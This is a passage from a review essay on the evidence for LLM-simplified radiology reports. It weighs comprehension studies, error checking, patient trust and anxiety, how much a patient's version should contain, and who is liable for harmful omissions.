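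False alarms are the main drawback. Shen and colleagues' model found 117 true errors in 800 real reports, but only 56.5% of its flags were correct, which implies about 90 false ones. In the Berlin study by Eminovic and colleagues, 64–68% of the blocked actions would have been harmless. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tries to reduce false alarms by having the model list possible errors in one step and re-examine them in the next.

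A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Take 1,000 rewrites, of which 72 contain an error, as in the pooled rate of 7.2%. Assume that a person reading a whole text catches two-thirds of the faulty ones, that the automatic check flags 80% of them, and that one flag in three is correct:

| Arrangement | Rewrites a person reads | Faulty rewrites that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 72 |
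| A person reads everything | 1,000 | 24 |
| A person reads flagged rewrites, without being told why | 173 | 34 |
| The flag points to the problem and the person always fixes it | 173 | 14 |

These inputs are guesses based on other tasks, and the last row is optimistic. But they suggest that triggers could cut the reading by more than four-fifths with a modest increase in errors, and that a good flag might even let fewer errors through than reading everything. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the check flags 80% of faulty rewrites. If it flagged only 40%, at least 43 faulty rewrites would reach patients, however good the reviewer was.

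To learn that percentage, a hospital would have to check a random sample of the unflagged rewrites against their originals, as well as the flagged ones. This fits the periodic sampling that Naidu and colleagues recommend. The sample has to be fairly large. If one unflagged rewrite in 100 had a serious omission, a clinician would need to check about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the clinician noticed the omission when it was there.

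## What patients understand from the simplified report

A clinician who approves a rewrite can judge whether it is accurate, but not whether the patient will understand it. Understanding can mean feeling that the report makes sense, being able to answer questions about it, or acting sensibly on it, for instance by turning up for the next scan. The woman with the lung nodule might give the vaguer of the two imagined rewrites of her report the highest score for clarity, yet be unable to say when her next scan is due.

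Most studies have measured only whether readers feel they understand the report. A few have tested readers' understanding with questions. None of these studies has measured what readers do afterwards, but at least one has asked people what they would do.

### How well patients think they understand

In the review by Alabed and colleagues, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding from 1 to 5. Simplified reports averaged 4.04 across 14 studies, and original reports averaged 2.16 across 11. In the ten studies where readers rated both versions, the average difference was 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46). Alabed and colleagues describe the increase from 2.16 to 4.04 as an 87% improvement, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.16 and 3.04, a 162% improvement.

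Alabed and colleagues warn that these scores are self-reported and that people sometimes think they understand a text when they don't. They want future studies to have readers answer questions about the report, summarize it or draw inferences from it. Participants also tended to be younger and better educated than typical patients, and only eight of the 38 studies recruited patients who were having a scan.

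The same caution applies to one of the most realistic trials. Prucker and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, which did not run the 2022 Munich study, enrolled 200 adults with cancer, average age 64, who had routine CT scans in April and May 2025 to check the state of their disease. According to The ASCO Post, the team alternately assigned 100 patients to a standard report and 100 to a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and a radiologist had to review every simplified report.

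Patients took an average of seven minutes to read the standard reports and two to read the simplified ones, according to ReachMD's *AI Revolutionizes Patient Understanding of CT Reports* (2025), and they found the simplified reports much easier to understand and more helpful. But the trial's main measure of comprehension was also a rating, with patients scoring their own mental effort, comprehension and view of the report on seven-point scales, according to Yee. The reading times are objective, but they don't show whether patients took in the same facts from both versions.

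The design may have favoured the simplified reports somewhat. When assignment alternates, staff can predict which version the next patient will get, which can influence whom they invite. The trial was also open-label, so patients and staff could know who had which version.

Clinicians corrected Llama's drafts before patients saw them, so the ratings apply to the corrected text. ReachMD gives an inaccuracy rate of 6% for the original drafts, and reviewers reportedly also found omissions in 7% and additions in 3%. A patient who pasted her report into the same model at home would get an uncorrected version.

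Even a reviewed text can contain errors and still get high ratings. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults in a hospital waiting area in Kiel either an invented brain MRI report or GPT-4o's simplification of it, without mentioning that AI was involved. The simplified version scored 4.00 out of 5 for clarity and structure, compared with 2.17 for the original, and 4.21 for overall impression, compared with 2.05.

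Two experienced radiologists had reviewed the simplified text, but it still contained three claims that the original did not support. It attributed the patient's headache to a meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining. It described the brain's blood supply as normal, although the original described only the arteries' appearance as unremarkable. It also interpreted a thickened sinus lining as mild chronic inflammation. Each participant read only one version, so those with the simplified report could not discover these additions. Horr and colleagues did not test comprehension.

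In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, a study in Milan, 314 patients compared ChatGPT's uncorrected rewrites of ten reports with the originals. They gave the rewrites a 4 or 5 for comprehensibility in 68.1% of ratings, and the originals in 40.4%. The researchers had checked the rewrites only for formatting problems and identifying details. When 20 physicians assessed the same texts, 28% of their ratings for correctness fell below "correct".

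In a Vermont trial by Berigan and colleagues, patients who got an LLM summary with their radiology report tended to report better understanding than those who got the report alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*. At Emory University in Atlanta, 100 patients used a web application with GPT-5 summaries of their reports, clickable definitions and short videos. RT Medical reports that their median self-rated comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5. Because patients had all three aids at once, the increase can't be attributed to the summaries alone, though 48% of patients found them the most helpful part.

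Radiologists edited the Emory summaries first, removing an average of 24.75 words from each and adding 0.13. If there was one summary per patient, they added only about 13 words in total. The word counts can't show whether GPT-5 omitted almost nothing important or the radiologists overlooked what was missing.

### When readers have to answer questions

The clearest evidence that simplified reports improve actual understanding comes from Mainz in Germany. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, recruited 576 adults without medical training through a hospital department of oral and facial surgery. A computer assigned each person one of five medical documents, in either its original form or a version simplified by ChatGPT. Participants rated the text and then answered multiple-choice questions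 about it. The questions were the same for both versions:

| Document | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% |
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average | 62.2% | 82.2% |

Only two of the five documents were radiology reports, but their combined result is similar to the overall one, averaging about 61% for the originals and 84% for the simplified versions. The improvement for the pathology report could be due to chance.

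Many people left before finishing the questions. For the CT report, 40 of the 59 people with the simplified version finished (68%), compared with 48 of the 56 with the original (86%). If those who struggled were most likely to leave, the simplified version's score is too high. For the MRI report, a larger share finished with the simplified version (81%, compared with 71%), and scores improved more than for the CT report, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A bigger limitation is that the study used only one CT report and one MRI report, and nobody was reading about their own health.

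A larger randomised trial found a much smaller benefit. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, gave 803 people either a real, anonymised brain MRI report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. Readers of the original averaged 5.61 out of 7 on a quiz, and readers of the simplified version averaged 5.78. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but amounted to about two and a half percentage points.

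One reason may be that the quiz was easy, since readers of the original report already got 80% of the answers right. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned 25 cents each. More than 90% had a degree, yet 73% scored below adequate health literacy on a standard reading test. This mismatch may mean that some people clicked through without reading closely, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

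Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, compared confidence with understanding directly. At the University of Colorado, four volunteers from a patient advisory council read 30 reports on scans of the brain, neck and spine, along with summaries that ChatGPT had written in October 2023. After each text, they rated their confidence and wrote down what they thought was the radiologist's main point. The researchers compared this with a radiologist's answer:

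| | After the original | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Confident of understanding | 26% | 98% |
| Main point matched the radiologist's | 60% | 74% |

The volunteers were right about the original reports more often than they were confident. They were almost always confident about the summaries but missed the main point about a quarter of the time. The summaries improved their understanding but raised their confidence much more. Unlike a patient who is unsure about a report, one who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask the doctor about it.

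After reading the summary, the volunteers gave answers that were more detailed or closer to the radiologist's in 23% of cases, and less detailed or further from the radiologist's in 6% (seven answers). The article does not describe any editing of the summaries before the volunteers read them, so these seven answers are among the few signs of how an unchecked rewrite can affect a reader's understanding. Four neuroradiologists who also assessed the summaries reported missing information in only 5% of their responses, but underemphasis of significant findings, including blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots, in 18%. The percentages are rough because there were only four volunteers, all aged over 55 and probably more used to medical language than most patients.

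The San Francisco team that compared three prompts on invented reports also ran a survey on lung screening. According to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, 1,815 online volunteers read three real, anonymised reports in July 2025. One was negative for cancer, one was mixed and one was highly suspicious. After each report, they read a version that ChatGPT had simplified and a radiologist had checked. They answered questions after each text, and their comprehension was better after the simplified version. The improvement was largest among people with lower English and health literacy, according to Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*.

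Everyone in that survey read the original report first, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same scan twice. The questions covered the main finding and the next step, the facts a patient most needs. Even after reading the simplified version, some people chose the wrong next step in the scenarios that called for action.

*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) compared three LLMs, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 320 reports, then tested simplified reports with 800 patients in a clinical setting. Both self-rated and tested comprehension improved, and anxiety fell. The abstract says only that these results were statistically significant (p < 0.05), and in a study this large a small effect can be significant. If there were two groups of 400, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation would be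 enough, slightly more than the benefit of about an eighth that Alarifi and colleagues found. The study also reports that some rewrites lacked anatomical details and that people with more education understood the reports better.

### Anxiety and what readers would do next

The studies found different effects on anxiety. It fell in the San Francisco survey and among the 800 patients, but Alarifi and colleagues found almost identical averages, 3.24 out of 5 with the simplified report and 3.23 with the original. They measured anxiety with only three questions, one adapted from a scale about dwelling on pain. Reading order may partly explain the San Francisco result, since people may calm down on a second reading whatever the wording.

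In the randomised comparison, people who got the clearer text showed no increase in anxiety. Alarifi and colleagues nevertheless argue that clearer reports can increase anxiety, which they call the "paradox of clarity". Participants who scored higher on the quiz were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), as were those with higher health literacy (0.28). But the randomised comparison is better evidence about cause. The correlation with quiz scores accounts for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety, and it could arise if people who read attentively both scored higher and took the imagined diagnosis more seriously.

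Lower anxiety is not always a good result. The liver rewrite that replaced a possible metastasis with "what it is" would probably worry a patient less than the original. A study that measures anxiety without checking what the reader knows can therefore count a harmful omission as a benefit.

The same problem affects the best available evidence on behaviour. After reading the simplified version, more of the San Francisco volunteers said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling their doctor the same day. RSNA presents this as a benefit, and it would spare clinics many unnecessary calls about harmless findings. But if a scan is highly suspicious for cancer, waiting is sensible only if the patient has an appointment soon. The volunteers were also imagining themselves as patients, and people may act differently when the scan is their own.

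### Trust

Patients' trust in simplified reports seems to depend partly on whether they know AI wrote them. In the only study in the review by Alabed and colleagues that measured trust, 32 patients gave simplified reports 4.09 out of 5 and radiologists' reports 4.48. Two later studies concealed the source of the texts. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients found the summaries much easier to understand than the originals, and those who read about a simple fistula (an abnormal channel near the anus) trusted the two versions about equally. In the Kiel study, the simplified report scored 4.03 on a combined scale for tone and trust, compared with 2.83 for the original.

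The text with that higher score contained three unsupported claims. Horr and colleagues caution that people may trust a text because it reads smoothly, whether or not it is reliable. If so, patients' trust in a text is a poor guide to whether it contains errors.

At Emory, patients were more cautious about AI summaries that no physician had edited. Only 54% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable with them, according to RT Medical.

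### Whether these tests could detect an omission

A comprehension test can reveal an omission only if it includes a question about the missing fact. Here is an imaginary quiz for someone who has read only the vague rewrite of the lung-screening report:

| Question | Text that contains the answer | Could the reader answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the spot? | Both | Yes |
| Is it probably harmless? | Both | Yes |
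| Is it new? | Original only | No |
| When is the next scan due? | Original only | No |
| What did the scan show in the liver? | Original only | No |

A researcher who wrote the questions from the rewrite would ask only the first two. A reader could score 100% on those but would score 40% on all five. The source of the questions therefore matters as much as the score, as does whether readers had already seen the missing fact in the original report.

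The studies with enough detail to judge compare like this:

| Study | Where the questions came from | Check of the rewrite before use | Had readers already seen the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz, five documents | "Each report", with the same questions for both versions | Yes, and the team chose a complete version | No |
| Online brain MRI trial | "The presented report" | None described | No |
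| Colorado, 30 reports | One open question about the main point | None described | Yes |
| San Francisco, lung screening | Main finding and next step | Yes, by a radiologist | Yes |

The Mainz test could not have detected a harmful omission, because Stephan and colleagues screened the rewrites for missing information first. They generated ten rewrites of each document, compared them with a checklist based on the original, and chose one that contained everything on the list. They found no lost information in any of the 50 rewrites. That is much better than Lyu's 4.8 missing facts per rewrite, but the Mainz prompt explicitly asked ChatGPT to preserve all relevant information, and the checklist may have had broader items. The 82.2% therefore measures only how well people understand a complete simplified text.

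The brain MRI trial comes closer, because Alarifi and colleagues describe no clinician's check of the rewrite and each person saw only one version. But they say only that they tailored the quiz to "the presented report". This could mean that both groups answered questions based on the original, or that each group's questions matched the version it had read. In the second case, a fact missing from the rewrite would also be missing from that group's quiz, and the two groups' scores would not be comparable.

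In the Colorado and San Francisco studies, readers read the original report before the simplified version, so they could have remembered a six-month scan even if the simplified version had left it out. Colorado readers were also asked only for the main point, so their answers would not have shown the loss of a secondary finding, such as the spot in the woman's liver.

Short quizzes can also fail to detect omissions. The number of answers that Stephan and colleagues analysed implies four questions per document. If a report has 25 facts and the rewrite omits five, about as many as in Lyu's test, four questions on randomly chosen facts would miss all five omissions 38% of the time. If the rewrite omits only one fact, they would miss it 84% of the time. Researchers usually ask about the most important facts, so their quizzes would be more likely than this to detect serious omissions and less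 likely to detect missing details.

The average quiz score can also rise when the simplified report omits a fact that the quiz tests. Suppose readers of an original report answer three questions correctly 50% of the time and a fourth 60% of the time. The simplified version raises the first three to 90% but omits the answer to the fourth, so readers have to guess among four options. The average still rises from 53% to 74%. Results for each question would show the loss. Stephan and colleagues published such results and report higher accuracy with the simplified versions across the individual questions, as expected from rewrites chosen for completeness.

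A more direct approach is to give people faulty rewrites on purpose. Omnicuris (2026) describes a 2025 study that did this by varying the quality of simplified reports from ChatGPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0, then examining whether evaluators could spot dangerous discrepancies. The researchers worked with 19 lay participants and a panel of specialists to develop a scoring guide for simplified reports. Such a study can measure what readers notice, which is different from what they understand after a normal reading.

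### Patients using a chatbot on their own reports

None of the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed examined patients who put their own radiology reports into an LLM, and neither did the later studies described here. The patients at Emory read about their own scans, but radiologists had edited the text. The online brain MRI trial used an apparently unchecked rewrite of somebody else's report.

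That trial at least tried to imitate a patient's request. Alarifi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for questions that patients commonly ask, then had ChatGPT and Gemini rank them by frequency. Both ranked "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" first, so the team used it as the prompt. They acknowledge that the ranking is not evidence of what patients type. A frightened patient might instead ask, "Is it cancer?", and get an answer that covers little else in the report.

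These studies also used fixed texts, whereas patients at home can ask the chatbot questions. Alabed and colleagues excluded research that dealt only with chatbot dialogues. After reading the vague rewrite, the woman with the nodule could ask "When should I have the next scan?", and the chatbot could find the date in the report she had pasted in. She is less likely to ask about the spot in her liver, because the rewrite doesn't mention it.

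## How much a patient's version should contain

Whether the rewrite should have mentioned that spot is debatable. The radiologist thought it was likely a cyst and recommended nothing, so an editor could defend leaving it out. The woman might still want to know about it, if only because another doctor may see it on a later scan and ask whether it is new. A count of missing facts can't distinguish a faulty omission from good editing.

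### Arguments for keeping everything

The argument for a rewrite that leaves nothing out is that patients have a right to know their own condition, can't validly accept or refuse care without adequate disclosure, and can't ask about a finding that nobody has shown them.

Lee and colleagues trace the right to know to the Declaration of Lisbon, the World Medical Association's statement of patients' rights. They argue that it doesn't depend on having a decision to make, so it would cover the liver cyst as well as the nodule. Having the original report in the portal isn't enough for a patient who wanted a rewrite because she couldn't follow the original. But the right seems to apply to everything the hospital gives her, taken together, so a short text can respect it if the rest is easy to find and read. Some people also want less information. One radiologist who reviewed rewrites for *Improving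 patient understanding of oncology imaging*, the Royal Marsden study, would want to know only whether the disease was better or worse, along with any important incidental findings.

Lee and colleagues argue that the liver rewrite, which replaced a possible metastasis with "what it is", weakens the legal validity of the patient's consent, because consent has to be fully informed, explicit and specific. A clinician has to explain a biopsy before the patient consents to it and can mention the possible cancer then. But a patient who lets the appointment lapse has also made a decision, and she may have had only the rewrite to base it on. Even so, adequate disclosure covers only what could affect the decision. In the two examples, one invented and one real, that means the lung nodule, the possible metastasis and the recommended scans, but probably not the normal heart size.

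The claim about unseen findings is harder to answer. A patient can ask whether there was anything else, and the doctor who ordered the scan can bring up what the rewrite left out, but doctors don't always do so. In *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, a study of unexpected findings that might be tumours, 72% of the patients went home directly from the emergency department, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. For such patients, their copy of the report may be the only reminder. Still, this claim doesn't require the rewrite to describe every finding. The eleven-word sentence "The report also lists two minor findings that need no follow-up" would let the reader ask what they are.

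### Arguments for leaving things out

The case for leaving some findings out of a patient's version starts with the harm that incidental findings can do. *High Prevalence of New Clinically Significant Findings in Patients With Embolic Stroke* cites a review of scans from 1,000 healthy volunteers in the UK Biobank research project. Radiologists reported 179 potentially serious incidental findings, and further assessment showed that 88% were false alarms. Some participants reported harm to their emotional well-being (16.9%), finances (8.9%), or work and activities (5.6%).

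These findings were not minor, however, and about 21 of the 179 were real. Omitting them all from the patients' versions would have hidden the real ones too, and it wouldn't have prevented the extra tests, because doctors would still have seen the findings in the original reports. The emergency department study estimates that 15–20% of its cases could be overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. The remedy for overdiagnosis is to decide better which findings to pursue, and a rewrite comes too late to affect that decision.

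Worry also depends on how patients learn of a finding. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of 2,049 people with lung nodules. At six to eight weeks, nearly half reported some distress about the nodule, and 7.2% reported severe distress. People were more distressed if no clinician had promptly told them about the nodule. Only about 6% of the people enrolled in the underlying trial answered, so the percentages are rough. The review also describes a project that gave a fact sheet to 101 patients with solid nodules of 3–8 mm, about the size of the one in the invented report. Afterwards, 84 said they were less anxious, though there was no comparison group. Both results suggest that a patient's version should explain a small nodule rather than omit it.

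Another remedy is to prepare patients before the scan. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* argues that doctors should warn them that unexpected findings are possible and can lead to distress, costs and further tests. Patients also may not want their reports edited to protect them from worry. According to *Patient experience of imaging reports*, a review of 13 studies, patients value direct access and accept responsibility for the possibility of reading bad news.

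A second argument is that people don't read long texts. *Understanding patient needs and gaps in radiology reports* examined patients' forum posts and found complaints about too much information. In the Milan study, *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, ChatGPT's rewrites were limited to 50 words, and patients preferred them to the radiologist's version in 63.3% of comparisons. The physicians found no rewrite that omitted which breast was affected or gave the wrong category on BI-RADS, the breast-imaging counterpart of Lung-RADS. They usually preferred the original for themselves (74%) but thought the short version was better for patients (81%).

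This shows that 50 words can hold the main facts of a breast report, which usually answers a single question. It doesn't show that patients prefer 50 plain words to 150, because the comparison was with a technical report. Readers don't always give up on fuller material. *Patients' and Providers' Preferences and Perceptions for Imaging Information for Patients* cites a survey of 193 women in which those who received an interactive web version of a breast imaging report spent more than twice as long on it as those with the standard report, and scored higher on an objective comprehension test.

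The strongest argument for including only selected information is that a complete report doesn't inform patients who can't understand it. HealthDay's *Patient-Centered Pathology Reports Improve Prostate Cancer Understanding* (2025) describes a study of prostate biopsy reports in which researchers randomly assigned 2,238 adults aged 55 to 84 to one of three formats. Only 39% of those given a university hospital's standard report could tell that it meant prostate cancer, compared with 56% for the Veterans Affairs format and 93% for a version designed for patients (Clarke, 2025, *Standard pathology reports may be difficult to understand*). These were pathology reports, which describe tissue, but radiology reports are also full of specialist terms. The result strongly supports plain language, but it supports omission only if the length of a plain, complete report would itself stop people from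 understanding it.

### Summaries and full-length rewrites at the Royal Marsden

The Royal Marsden study is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. GPT-4 wrote a summary and a full-length plain version of each of 60 CT reports, 30 from patients with lung cancer and 30 from patients with bowel cancer. Three radiologists scored the lung rewrites and three others the bowel rewrites, with the originals available. The lung radiologists preferred the summaries and rated them more complete, while the bowel radiologists preferred the full-length versions.

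It seems odd that a summary could be more complete than a full-length text. Part of the answer is the statement the radiologists scored, which was that the version "includes relevant clinical information". A summary that puts the tumour's progress in plain view can do well on this even if it omits a dozen normal results. The study did not test any explanation, but the radiologists' written comments give some clues:

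| Type of comment | Lung summaries | Lung full-length | Bowel summaries | Bowel full-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Missing information | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Terms too complex | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Misleading simplification | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Too much information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The lung radiologists reported no missing information in either version, so gaps in the longer texts can hardly explain why they preferred the summaries. They reported twice as many factual errors in the longer texts, which may have lowered their overall opinion of those texts. This is consistent with their scores, which favoured the summaries on all five questions. They even rated the summaries more readable, although they complained about difficult terms in them twice as often.

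In the bowel group, the radiologists found more errors in the summaries than in the full-length versions, and twice as many omissions. One summary had no concluding opinion and omitted lymphangitis, which in a cancer patient can mean that the disease has spread through the lymph vessels. The full-length versions also had faults, such as one that called bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs "lung cancer spots", which a patient could take to mean a second cancer.

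The disease may not explain the difference, because each group had its own radiologists. Three who like short texts and three who like long ones could have produced the same pattern. The groups' preferences cancel out in the combined results, which the researchers suggest may be a case of Simpson's paradox. But in that paradox, pooling the data hides or reverses a trend that the separate groups share, and these groups disagreed. Having all six radiologists score both sets would show whether the disease or the reader mattered more.

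The summaries and full-length versions that the study compared differed in intended use as well as length. The summary prompt specified "professional language" that somebody could easily explain to a patient, while the full-length prompt specified simple language that a patient could understand unaided. This difference probably accounts for the extra complaints about terminology in the summaries.

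Three patient representatives reviewed ten reports from each group and preferred the full-length versions overall, even for lung cancer, where they also rated them more accessible and more beneficial. The researchers had given them only reports whose two rewrites had both scored above 4 out of 5 for factual correctness. This removed the worst errors, so the longer lung cancer texts may have been better than the ones the radiologists saw. Three people with experience of imaging research also can't represent patients in general. One of them pointed out that needs differ even within a family: "I want to read the full report and my husband the summary report".

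### A short version, a fuller one and the original

That couple could both have what they want if the portal offered several versions. Lee and colleagues propose a simplified summary with a more detailed version beside it, and Alabed and colleagues suggest concise summaries alongside detailed explanations. Patients also want to see the original. Some people worry that several versions would confuse patients, but Lee and colleagues reply that withholding information on that assumption could be paternalistic, and they would offer a follow-up consultation instead.

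For the woman with the lung nodule, the short version might read: "You have a new 5 mm spot in your right lung. It is probably harmless, but you should have another scan in six months. The report also describes a spot in your liver, likely a cyst, and some normal results." That is 40 words, fewer than the Milan limit. The fuller version could then add the rest:

| In the original | Short version | Fuller version |
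|---|---|---|
| New 5 mm solid nodule, right upper lobe, probably benign | All but "solid" and the part of the lung | Everything, with an explanation of "nodule" |
| Lung-RADS 3 | Left out | The category and its meaning |
| Repeat low-dose CT in six months | "Another scan in six months" | The type of scan and the reason for it |
| 9 mm liver focus, likely a cyst | Mentioned, without its size | Its size, and why the scan could not settle what it is |
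| Three normal results | "Some normal results" | One sentence each |

A short version loses very little here. A cancer follow-up with ten findings, four of them changed, would be much harder to fit into 40 words, and somebody would have to decide which changes to leave for the fuller version.

Co-design studies, in which patients help to plan a service, support offering both a plain-English summary and the full report. Lockwood and Mitchell (2025), in *A co-designed patient reported experience measure*, worked with 28 members of the public in south-east England on a questionnaire about receiving X-ray results. Participants gave high importance to questions about plain-English summaries, access to the full report and time to reflect before talking to a doctor. They cared less about the report's layout. These rankings show what participants thought worth asking patients about, so they are only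 indirect evidence of what a report should contain.

Patients also ask for things the original report may not contain. Researchers interviewed 15 patients and eight medical experts for *Creating patient-centered radiology reports to empower patients undergoing prostate magnetic resonance imaging*. The patients wanted everyday terms, concise language, definitions, next steps and some context for the numbers. All the patients and experts wanted the report to give the risk that a biopsy would find cancer. The co-design studies that Alabed and colleagues cite add advice on urgency and prognosis, questions to take to the consultation, and annotated images.

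An LLM told to keep strictly to the report can't supply a biopsy risk that the radiologist never gave. A figure from its training would be an addition in the sense used here, and it could be wrong, so the hospital would have to provide the figure. Both complete and selective rewrites therefore lack some of what patients most want.

Offering several versions also doesn't help a patient who reads only the short one. If it is as vague as the rewrite imagined earlier, she has no reason to open the next version and may never learn about the six-month scan. She may still feel well informed, as the Colorado volunteers nearly always did after reading a summary. People who find reading hard already have the most trouble getting information, and they are probably the most likely to stop early, so they could learn the least. Nobody seems to know how many readers go on to the fuller version.

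The short version therefore has to be safe to read alone. It needs every finding that requires action, the radiologist's level of certainty about it, and the next step with its date. It should also indicate roughly what it has left out. By this standard, omitting the Lung-RADS category is good editing, because "probably harmless" and "six months" already cover what it means for her, but omitting the six months is a fault, even if the fuller version includes it.

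More versions also give clinicians more text to check, when they already have little time to review one rewrite. If the model writes each version separately, they may contradict each other. Writing the short version from the fuller one makes them more likely to agree, but the extra rewriting can make a tentative finding sound certain. Horr and colleagues would keep the conventional report as the authoritative document and treat the AI version as an adjunct. Under that rule, the conventional report prevails when the two disagree, but a patient who can't read it won't notice the disagreement.

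### Who answers for a harmful omission

Suppose the woman's simplified report leaves out the six-month scan, she never has it, and the nodule turns out to be cancer. If the hospital issued the report, the clinician who approved it, the hospital that chose the system and the company that built the system could each be at fault.

Lee and colleagues describe a shift in how official and professional bodies divide this responsibility. Traditionally, the licensed physician is responsible for anything a patient receives, and they cite 2024 guidance from the US Federation of State Medical Boards that applies this to AI tools. They read a position paper from the American College of Physicians and the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act as extending accountability to developers and to the institutions that use their systems. Of these three documents, only the EU Act is law. They discuss the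 Act's duties for high-risk systems but don't examine whether a tool that only rewords reports would count as one, so their reading may not apply to every product.

When responsibility is shared, nobody may end up with it. Lee and colleagues warn of "moral crumple zones", where it is unclear whether the developer, the institution or the clinician is accountable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash, and in these arrangements someone tends to absorb the blame. For example, a radiologist with a few seconds to approve each draft could be blamed for an omission that the hospital's own schedule made likely. Keeping the original and the rewrite clearly apart would at least show where the error arose.

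If no clinician read the text, the hospital can less easily blame one. It would also find it hard to deny responsibility for an answer Emmie gave inside its own portal, although the lack of transcripts would make the omission hard to trace.

The laws that give patients access to their reports, such as the US information-blocking rule and the European right of access, cover the record itself and don't specify which findings a plain-language version must include. Hospitals can't easily cite a regulator's approval either. When Alabed and colleagues published their review in February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology, but none used a generative LLM for clinical reporting. The review lists liability, disclaimers and responsibility for releasing the text among the open questions. In England, according to the Royal Marsden study, guidance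 issued by the health service and two professional bodies in March 2025 describes the imaging report as a medical opinion that will contain medical terms. It allows a footnote to warn patients of this.

If the woman made the rewrite herself with a public chatbot, neither the hospital nor a clinician was involved. The radiologist is responsible for the original report, which stated the recommendation correctly. That leaves the chatbot's developer and the patient as the parties who might be responsible. She would have trouble proving what went wrong unless she had saved the answer, because the same prompt could produce a rewrite with nothing missing the next time. She would bear the medical consequences whatever a court might decide about the developer. The Royal Marsden team urges caution about patients using LLMs without a health professional to discuss the results.

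Her doctor still has the original report, however, and its recommendation applies even though the chatbot left it out. If the clinic books the six-month scan directly from that report, she will get the appointment whichever version she has read.
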